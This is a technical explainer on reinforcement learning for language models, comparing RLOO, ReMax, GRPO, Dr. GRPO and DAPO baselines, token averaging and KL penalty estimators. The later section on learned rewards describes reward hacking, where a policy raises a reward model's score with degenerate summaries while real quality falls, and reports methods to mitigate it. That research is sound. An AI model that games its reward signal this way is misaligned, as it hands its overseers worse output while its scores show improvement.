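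The comparison with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on only the best answer in each group, is more convincing because both methods sampled the same number of answers. With two answers per prompt, RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% over the three set-ups and RAFT's averaged 56.1%. RAFT reached only 59.5% even with four answers, so bad answers evidently contain useful information. RLOO also lost less reward than RAFT when Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the scores, since RAFT depends entirely on identifying the best answer correctly.

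### The greedy answer as a baseline

ReMax, another method from the same period, uses a single extra answer as the baseline. The policy writes it greedily, always taking the most probable next token, and the reward model scores it:

$$b(x) = r(x,\bar y), \qquad \bar y_t = \arg\max_a\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,\bar y_{<t})$$

The name combines REINFORCE with this argmax, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). If the greedy answer to the example prompt scores 4, the four sampled answers get advantages of −3, −2, −1 and +2. The greedy answer does not depend on the sampled ones, so the gradient is unbiased, as in RLOO.

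ReMax needs only one sampled answer per prompt, but it also has to generate a greedy answer, which contributes no gradient of its own. With the same two generations, RLOO learns from both answers. The greedy score can also be far from the average score of sampled answers. If greedy answers usually score higher, most samples get a negative advantage. The gradient estimate is still right on average, but it is noisier than necessary.

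### The baseline with the least noise

How noisy a baseline makes the gradient depends on more than the rewards. Write $s = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for an answer's gradient direction. Every valid baseline gives the same expected gradient, so the variance is lowest where $\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2(R-b)^2\big]$ is lowest. This is a quadratic in $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

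$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

The best baseline is therefore a mean of the rewards that gives more weight to answers with large gradients. In the earlier example with two one-token replies, reply A had a probability of 0.8, a reward of 10 and a derivative of 0.2, while reply B had a probability of 0.2, a reward of 8 and a derivative of −0.8. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.04 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.64 × 8) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 8.4, the value that removed all the noise.

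For language models, long answers probably get more weight, because their gradients sum more terms. Suppose that $\|s\|^2$ grows in proportion to length, and that in the group of four the answer with reward 1 has 400 tokens and the others have 100 each. The best baseline is then 2.14 instead of 3.

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) extend the formula to training with a KL penalty in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The reward in the weighted mean then has to include the penalty. They also raise the learning rate when the gradient estimate is less noisy relative to its size. If $S$ is the squared size of the true gradient divided by the variance of a single-sample estimate, and $N$ is the number of prompts in the batch, the learning rate is $NS/(1+NS)$ times its maximum. That is half the maximum when $NS$ is 1 and 90% when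 it is 9.

In their experiments on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base, the baseline and the learning rate each improved the results, and using both worked best. But the learning rate also improved RLOO, ReMax and GRPO with their ordinary baselines, so the combined method's lead is not entirely due to a better baseline. The weighted mean also has a practical drawback, because it needs a gradient norm for each answer, whereas ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients over a batch. TETHER's mixed baseline doesn't need these norms because the trainer fits it to the rewards alone, which is simpler but ignores gradient size.

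### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the advantages the same spread for every prompt whose answers receive unequal rewards. One benefit is that the reward's scale no longer matters. A checker that awards 1 and 0 produces the same GRPO advantages as one that awards 1 and −1, whereas switching from the first checker to the second doubles every RLOO advantage.

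Dividing by the standard deviation also removes how much the rewards differ. Rewards of 2.98, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.03 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.0187, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, the same as for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Under the usual preference model, people would choose the best answer over the worst 99.3% of the time in the original group but only 51.2% of the time in the near-tied group. RLOO's advantages for the near-tied group are a hundredth of those for the original group. Under GRPO, reward model errors that are too small to matter elsewhere can determine the whole update for a near-tied group.

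The same problem arises when a trainer adds small bonuses to verifiable rewards. Suppose four wrong answers earn 0 for correctness, plus 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 for brevity. These are the original rewards divided by 100, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.60. *EFRame* (2025) warns that this can teach a model to give short wrong answers, and uses plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

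### Easy and hard prompts

With right-or-wrong rewards, the effect of the division has an exact form. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update for the prompt, before clipping and length averaging, is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

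where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradient directions of the correct and incorrect answers. To see why, note that each correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each incorrect one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaging over the group gives both $\bar s_+$ and $-\bar s_-$ the factor $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, which equals $\sigma$. Without the division the factor is $\sigma^2$. The table shows both for groups of eight.

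| Correct answers | GRPO advantage, correct | GRPO advantage, incorrect | Update size, GRPO | Update size, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues call the result a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts get more weight than they would without the division. Practitioners sometimes overstate this bias. For instance, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. The one unusual answer does get a larger advantage, 2.65, but the other seven get small ones, and the update for the whole prompt is still smaller than for an even split. It is 66% of the even-split size under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

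Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards also changes what training maximises. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average pass rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a one-point gain counts 2.3 times as much at a pass rate of 5% as at 50%. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that extremely easy or hard prompts contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it.

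Whether that is a fault depends on the prompts. Lambert points out that a hard problem with one correct answer among many wrong ones may be the kind a model should learn from, and dropping the division reduces its weight. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised pass rates on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the simulation doesn't capture how learning on one problem affects the others. The case for extra weight is weaker for very easy prompts, because the policy has little room to improve on them.

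The large individual advantages can themselves be a problem. The largest possible advantage in a group of $G$ answers is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight answers and 3.87 for 16. In *Towards Better Training Signal*, Huang, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the product of probability ratio and advantage during training on mathematics and found a long positive tail on hard prompts and a long negative tail on easy prompts. Their method removes the gradient of any token whose product lies outside a fixed range. At its best checkpoints, it scored a modest 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO.

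### Groups that teach nothing

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. This holds for RLOO and Dr. GRPO as much as for GRPO. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of an empty group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

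When all answers in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. For a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups of eight, almost always because every answer is correct, and in 19% of groups of 16. At a pass rate of 50%, it happens in only 0.8% of groups of eight. Averaged over the problems in Big-Math, the rate for groups of eight is 44%, so nearly half the sampling would be wasted.

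A learned reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, so in RLHF the advantages in a group are seldom all zero. Some groups have nearly equal scores, however, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes their advantages about as large as those in groups with widely different scores.

*DAPO* handles empty groups with dynamic sampling. The trainer samples answers to a set of prompts, discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient, so the benefit comes from the prompts that replace them. As the policy improves, the share of prompts with only correct answers grows, so if they weren't replaced, fewer prompts would contribute to each update and the gradient would get noisier.

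Dynamic sampling, the last of *DAPO*'s changes, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single step. An eight-point gain is also less likely to be due to chance than the one- or two-point gains from some of the other steps.

The price is extra sampling. At a rate of 44% empty groups, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many prompts. The team behind *DAPO* reports that this hardly affected total training time, because a few very long answers determine how long each round of sampling takes, and training needed fewer steps. Counted in answers generated, the picture is less favourable. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, measured how many answers each method had to generate to reach a given accuracy in mathematics:

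| Model size | Answers per prompt | GRPO | DAPO | Pilot-Commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 128 | 16.0 million | 42.0 million | 10.6 million |
| 4B | 64 | 2.5 million | Never reached | 1.7 million |
| 8B | 64 | 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 14B | 64 | 4.1 million | 4.9 million | 2.2 million |

The Pilot-Commit paper's version of DAPO sampled three times as many prompts as it trained on at every step, which may be more than it needed to fill the batch. Pilot-Commit reduces sampling by testing prompts first. With 64 answers per prompt, it generates 16, keeps the prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75%, and generates the other 48 only for those. The range extends further below 50% than above it because hard prompts tend to become more informative as the policy improves, while easy ones become less so. With 16 answers per prompt, the savings over GRPO disappeared for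 the smallest and largest models and were modest for the other two.

A trainer can also sample larger groups of answers for hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that for a prompt with a 50% pass rate, 11 answers bring the expected GRPO update to 95% of its size in a very large group. At a 5% pass rate, this takes 69 answers, and the common group size of eight gives only about half the large-group update. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, used this idea to train a customer-service agent with automatically checked outcomes. They sampled 16 conversations for tasks that had failed every recent trial, eight for tasks with mixed results and five for tasks that had always succeeded. Of 112 tasks that had failed all four earlier trials, 70 then produced at least one success and one failure, and so provided a gradient.

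### How to average over tokens

Once every token has an advantage, the trainer still has to combine the tokens' terms into one objective, and the choice of divisor affects how long the answers become. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$ of answer $i$, the three common rules are

$$\text{GRPO:}\ \ \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{DAPO:}\ \ \frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |y_i|} \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO:}\ \ \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

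where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum length. GRPO averages within each answer first, DAPO averages over all tokens together, and Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant whatever the lengths.

Suppose a group has two correct answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and two incorrect answers of the same lengths. The table shows how heavily each rule weights the advantage when $L$ = 2,000.

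| Rule | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long incorrect answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token of the short one gets, which favors longer incorrect answers. Among correct answers, GRPO favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets ten times the reinforcement. The policy gradient is a sum over tokens, so dividing it by anything other than a constant distorts it. DAPO weights all tokens in a group equally, but its divisor still depends on the sampled lengths, so tokens count for less in a group of long answers than in a group of short ones.

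The problem is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by the length of the response, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect the practice came from pretraining, where every text fills a context of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

The effect was tested by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on competition mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, answers at first became longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, incorrect answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar length difference. The experiments removed the length divisor and the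 standard deviation together, so they don't fully isolate the divisor's effect. GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts, which tend to need longer answers, could also have contributed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias may also explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer length during training, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their figures give only limited support for this. Incorrect answers were on average 1.67 times as long as correct ones in the base model (1,039 versus 621 characters) and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero (8,206 versus 4,965). If the divisor had been the main cause of the growth, this ratio should have risen. The comparison is rough, however, because the trained model fails on a different and probably harder set of questions.

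Other experiments found a bias in the same direction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on incorrect answers contributed significantly to the lengthening, and that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and incorrect answers. The effect on accuracy appears small. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same pattern of results after switching to Dr. GRPO's unbiased version. In *DAPO*, averaging over all tokens raised the AIME score from 41 to 42. The team valued the change more for stability, because averaging per answer had penalised long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly, which had increased both entropy and length.

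Weighting every token equally also has a drawback, because one very long answer can dominate the update. Zhang and colleagues therefore average over the tokens of each conversation first, as GRPO does, so that long conversations do not outweigh short ones. Lambert adds that the balance can shift again when a trainer sums gradients from several small batches before each update, because a rule such as DAPO's then uses a different divisor for each batch.

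## Learned rewards: the KL penalty and errors in the score

A reward model learns human preferences from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy can raise its score by writing text that the model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Answer checkers, by contrast, are rarely wrong, so a higher reward from one usually means the policy has become better at the task.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The share of summaries that beat a human-written one peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by the end of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. One of the trained model's summaries was a string of fragments separated by slashes.

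### How the penalty limits a mistaken score

The KL penalty limits how much the policy can gain from such mistakes. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it one point above all other answers, all of which get the same score. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under this objective writes the bad answer 0.7% of the time. This rises to 13% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty protects well against errors that are small compared with $\beta$ and poorly against larger ones. It also limits real improvements by the same formula, because it doesn't depend on whether a score is correct.

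Clipping cannot keep the policy close to the reference model, because it only limits the distance from the policy that sampled the latest batch. A token's probability could rise from 0.0001 under the reference model to 0.91 after 50 batches without its ratio in any batch exceeding 1.2. Its log ratio against the reference model would then be 9.1.

### Where the penalty enters the computation

PPO for RLHF turns the penalty into a reward for each token:

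$$r_t = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far. The last token also receives the reward model's score. RLOO adds up the penalties and subtracts the total from the response's score before comparing responses. GRPO computes its advantages from the scores alone and puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term.

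For example, suppose a three-token response has a score of 2 and log ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7, with $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows the reward each method credits to each token before subtracting a baseline, with $\lambda = 1$ for PPO.

| Token | Penalty | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2, with the penalty in the loss |
| Second | −0.01 | 1.94 | 1.90 | 2, with the penalty in the loss |
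| Third | 0.07 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 2, with the penalty in the loss |

PPO's advantage for a token leaves out the KL penalties on earlier tokens, which that token could not have affected. RLOO includes them, which adds noise but no bias. When $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO's advantages also depend on how well the value model predicts later penalties.

Because of where GRPO places the KL penalty, it divides the scores by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ but does not divide the penalty. Maximising $r/\sigma - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is equivalent to maximising $r - \beta\sigma D_{\text{KL}}$, so the effective penalty strength is $\beta\sigma$. This is 1.87$\beta$ for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, but 0.0187$\beta$ for scores of 2.98, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.03. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the score, when the answers' scores differ least.

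### Three estimators and the gradients they produce

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so trainers estimate it from the sampled tokens. The three common estimators are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

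PPO and RLOO normally use $k_1$ in the reward, and GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss. On samples from the current policy, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the true divergence, while $k_2$ generally does not. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative, and it is usually less noisy.

But training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient. The policy affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, by changing the value of $k$ for each sample and by changing which samples occur:

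$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

Putting $k$ in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. For $k_1$ the first term is zero, because the reference model's probability does not depend on $\theta$ and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero. The second term is then the whole gradient, so $k_1$ gives the correct gradient in the reward but one that averages to zero in the loss.

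An example with two possible tokens illustrates the differences. The policy gives token A a probability of 0.8, and the reference model gives each token 0.5. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and raising it makes A more likely. The true divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 0.222. Because the gradient is positive, minimising the penalty lowers A's probability toward the reference model's 0.5.

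| Estimator | Average value | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

The least accurate estimate, $k_2$, has the correct gradient when it is in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds in general for fresh samples when the response counts as one action. In this example, putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. Token B is already less likely than under the reference model, so its $k_3$ is large and positive (0.58), and subtracting $k_3$ from the token's reward makes the token even less likely.

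In the loss, $k_3$ produces the gradient of a different penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. Both penalties are lowest when the two models agree, but they resist drift with different strengths. Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which are $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the intended penalty and $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for $k_3$ in the loss. These factors are 4.6 and 0.99 for a token that the policy makes 100 times as likely as the reference model does, and −4.6 and −99 for a token it makes a hundredth as likely. A policy that exploits a reward model makes some previously rare text common, and $k_3$ in the loss corrects each sample of that text only weakly.

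Penalties in the loss also miss the effects of early tokens on later ones. Suppose both models give the first word of a response the same probability, but that word leads into a passage where their probabilities differ greatly. A token-level loss doesn't penalize the first word. With $k_1$ in the reward, the first word's return includes the later penalties. Tang and Munos show that even a token-level loss with the right gradient at each position gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. This applies to $k_2$ as well when a trainer computes it token by token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) is based on averaging over the whole vocabulary at each position, which reduces the noise from sampling a single token. Differentiating each position separately still misses the effect on later ones.

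### What the choice of estimator changes in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using RLOO advantages and fresh samples. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at all four penalty strengths. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four. In a smaller run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Liu and colleagues found that training with $k_1$ in the loss looked almost the same as training without a penalty. Both outcomes fit the theory, because $k_1$ in the loss adds only noise, and models may differ in how much noise they tolerate.

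The two usual configurations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, were both stable. At $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher by the following relative amounts:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The same $\beta$ restrains the policy by different amounts in the two configurations, and accuracy fell in both as $\beta$ rose. Part of the gap may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than from a better gradient. Liu and colleagues compared $k_2$ with $k_3$ in the loss and found that $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference model and made rewards less variable.

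The choice matters less while the policy stays near the reference model, where the two directions of the KL divergence are almost equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$, and $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at a given divergence as the correct gradient. When they trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models were far apart at the start, and $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

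Reusing old samples introduces another error if the penalty isn't weighted by the probability ratio. A penalty in PPO's reward gets this ratio from the clipped objective, but implementations of GRPO usually omit it from their separate penalty term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that different penalties need when samples are reused. For the token-level divergence, the trainer can multiply $k_1$ or $k_3$ by the ratio and differentiate the product. This also corrects the gradient on fresh samples, because differentiating the ratio supplies the missing second term. In the two-token example, $k_3$ then gives 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

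Even an inexact penalty can help when samples are stale. When Shah and colleagues let the sampler lag the trainer by up to 20 updates on an arithmetic puzzle, both usual configurations stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. All these tests used checked answers or imitation, so they show which implementations train well but not which best prevents reward hacking. For RLHF, $k_1$ in the reward is still the sensible default because it optimises the intended penalty and includes effects on later tokens.

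### How a small error changes an advantage

A correctly implemented KL penalty still leaves errors in the reward model's scores, and comparing answers can magnify them. Suppose the reward model gives four answers scores of 2.98, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.03, but the last score is 0.05 too high and should be 2.98. The table compares the advantages computed from the actual scores with those computed from the corrected ones.

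| Answer | Actual score | Corrected score | Dr. GRPO, actual | Dr. GRPO, corrected | GRPO, actual | GRPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.98 | 2.98 | −0.02 | −0.0075 | −1.07 | −0.90 |
| Second | 2.99 | 2.99 | −0.01 | +0.0025 | −0.53 | +0.30 |
| Third | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | +0.0125 | 0 | +1.51 |
| Fourth | 3.03 | 2.98 | +0.03 | −0.0075 | +1.60 | −0.90 |

One error gives two answers' advantages the wrong sign, because overrating the fourth answer also raises the mean that the second has to beat. Training now makes the fourth answer more likely when it should make it less likely. Its mistaken advantage is tiny under Dr. GRPO, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it 53 times as large, about the same as a clear winner's. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same error of 0.05 on the last answer flips no advantage between positive and negative, and the best answer's GRPO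 advantage stays at 1.60.

### Weighting answers by how robust their sign is

Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, a method based on how much the reward model would have to change to flip an advantage's sign. The method uses Dr. GRPO's advantages and has four steps.

1. The final layer of a typical reward model computes the score as $w\cdot h_j + b$, where the vector $h_j$ represents answer $j$ and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. Subtracting the group's mean score gives the advantage $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's mean vector.
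2. If $w$ changes by a vector of length $\epsilon$, the advantage changes by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that can bring it to zero, the sign-preservation radius, is therefore

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

3. The trainer replaces each advantage with its worst value for any change up to $\epsilon$, which works out as

$$\tilde A_j = \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j$$

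4. The trainer sets $\epsilon$ to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch. At a quantile of 0.4, 40% of the answers have a radius below $\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a group of three might look like this:

| Answer | Advantage | Distance from the mean vector | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.6 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.2 |
| Second | +0.6 | 4 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.2 |
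| Third | −1.2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.6 |

The first two answers have the same advantage, but the second is more unusual, so a smaller change to the reward model could flip the sign of its advantage.

The method gives doubtful answers a negative weight, which reverses their updates. At a quantile of 0.4, this happens to 40% of all answers. The reversal also makes the adjusted advantage jump when the original advantage crosses zero. If an answer's distance is 2, an advantage of +0.01 becomes −0.39 and an advantage of −0.01 becomes +0.39. A tiny scoring error can therefore still reverse an update in a near-tied group, and the update is no longer tiny. Setting negative weights to zero would avoid the jump, but Ono and colleagues chose not to.

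GRPO and PPO both need approximations instead of the exact formula, GRPO because changing $w$ also changes the standard deviation, and PPO because its advantages can have different signs within one response.

### Results on summaries and instructions

The experiments used a stronger model in place of human judges, either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. This judge labelled pairs of answers to train a smaller reward model, which then supplied the reward for training the policy. The judge also compared the policy's answers with reference answers, and the scores are the policy's win rates at the end of training. BSPO keeps the policy close to text in the reward model's training data, and AdvPO lowers rewards that it estimates to be uncertain.

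| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
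| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO won in five of the six settings and added almost no training time. On the instruction task, ordinary Dr. GRPO left both models worse than before training. However, much of SignCert-PO's 39-point gain on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding the late collapse. Comparing each method's best checkpoint reduces the gap to about 6 points (62.1% against 55.8%). Stopping at the best checkpoint would therefore give most of the benefit without the new method, but identifying that checkpoint requires a trustworthy outside judge.

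Choosing the quantile also requires such a judge. With Pythia 1B, a quantile of 0.1 gave a win rate of 20.3%, no better than Dr. GRPO, while 0.4 gave 60.0%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, none of the six quantiles beat Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the comparison is fair but the absolute results are optimistic.

The size of the advantage explains most of the gain. Answers with low weights stood out mainly for their small advantages rather than for being unusual, and a variant that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B. This fits the near-tie example, where small advantages flip most easily.

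SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$, quality collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO with the same penalty.

### Scaling, whitening and capping the scores

Trainers can also transform the scores before computing advantages. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the strength of the KL penalty. Doubling them has the same effect on the objective as halving $\beta$ and doubling the learning rate.

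Whitening subtracts the mean score of a whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Unlike GRPO's division within each group, this keeps the differences between nearly tied answers small. If the batch has a standard deviation of 1.87, the overrated answer's advantage of 0.03 becomes 0.016 instead of 1.60. But if the trainer subtracts the KL penalty after whitening, the weight of the score relative to the penalty changes during training. When the standard deviation of the scores halves, the same difference in raw score counts twice as much relative to the penalty.

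Capping the scores removes the incentive to raise a score past the cap, which helps if the most overrated answers have the highest scores. It also changes other answers' advantages. Capping scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 at 4 lowers the mean, which is subtracted from each score, from 3 to 2.5, so the third answer's advantage rises from 0 to 0.5. Two answers that score above the cap become tied even if one is much better.

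Enlarging small score differences can also help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient for a prompt is small when the penalised scores of the policy's answers hardly vary. This is true even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly, so without rescaling the policy learns slowly from them. Rescaling speeds up learning from small differences whether they are accurate or come from errors in the score.

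There is little evidence on how these options compare in RLHF. Qi and colleagues tested unnormalised advantages on a task where answers were scored by checking them, and none of the experiments described here compares scaling, whitening and capping with the same preference-trained reward model. But Dr. GRPO's collapse on Pythia 1B shows that leaving out GRPO's division is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

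### When the reward model is systematically wrong

Subtracting the group mean removes any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, such as a reward model overrating them all by five points. An error linked to a trait that varies between answers, such as length, flattery or a style of interaction, remains in the advantages. Larger groups do not average it out because it has the same direction in every batch. On Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO reached 26.2% with four answers per prompt, 21.0% with eight and 23.2% with 16.

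SignCert-PO can also miss such errors, because its radius measures how sensitive a sign is, not whether it is correct. If the reward model has learned a strong preference for long answers, a bad long answer can have a large advantage and a large radius. Ono and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that combining several reward models has the same weakness when they all share the preference. When they lowered scores on which three reward models disagreed, the win rate on Pythia 1B was only 6.1%.

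Better information about preferences addresses the cause. Training the reward model on about five times as many comparisons raised Dr. GRPO's win rate on Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 63.3%, slightly above SignCert-PO's win rate with the smaller set. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed raised Dr. GRPO's win rate to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%. Most of these results come from single runs. The benefit of more data was limited, and with 20 times as many comparisons, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO at every quantile.

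A trainer can also keep using the human comparisons directly. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, combine a loss on preferred and rejected answers with a loss on newly sampled, scored answers:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{preferences}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{rewards}}$$

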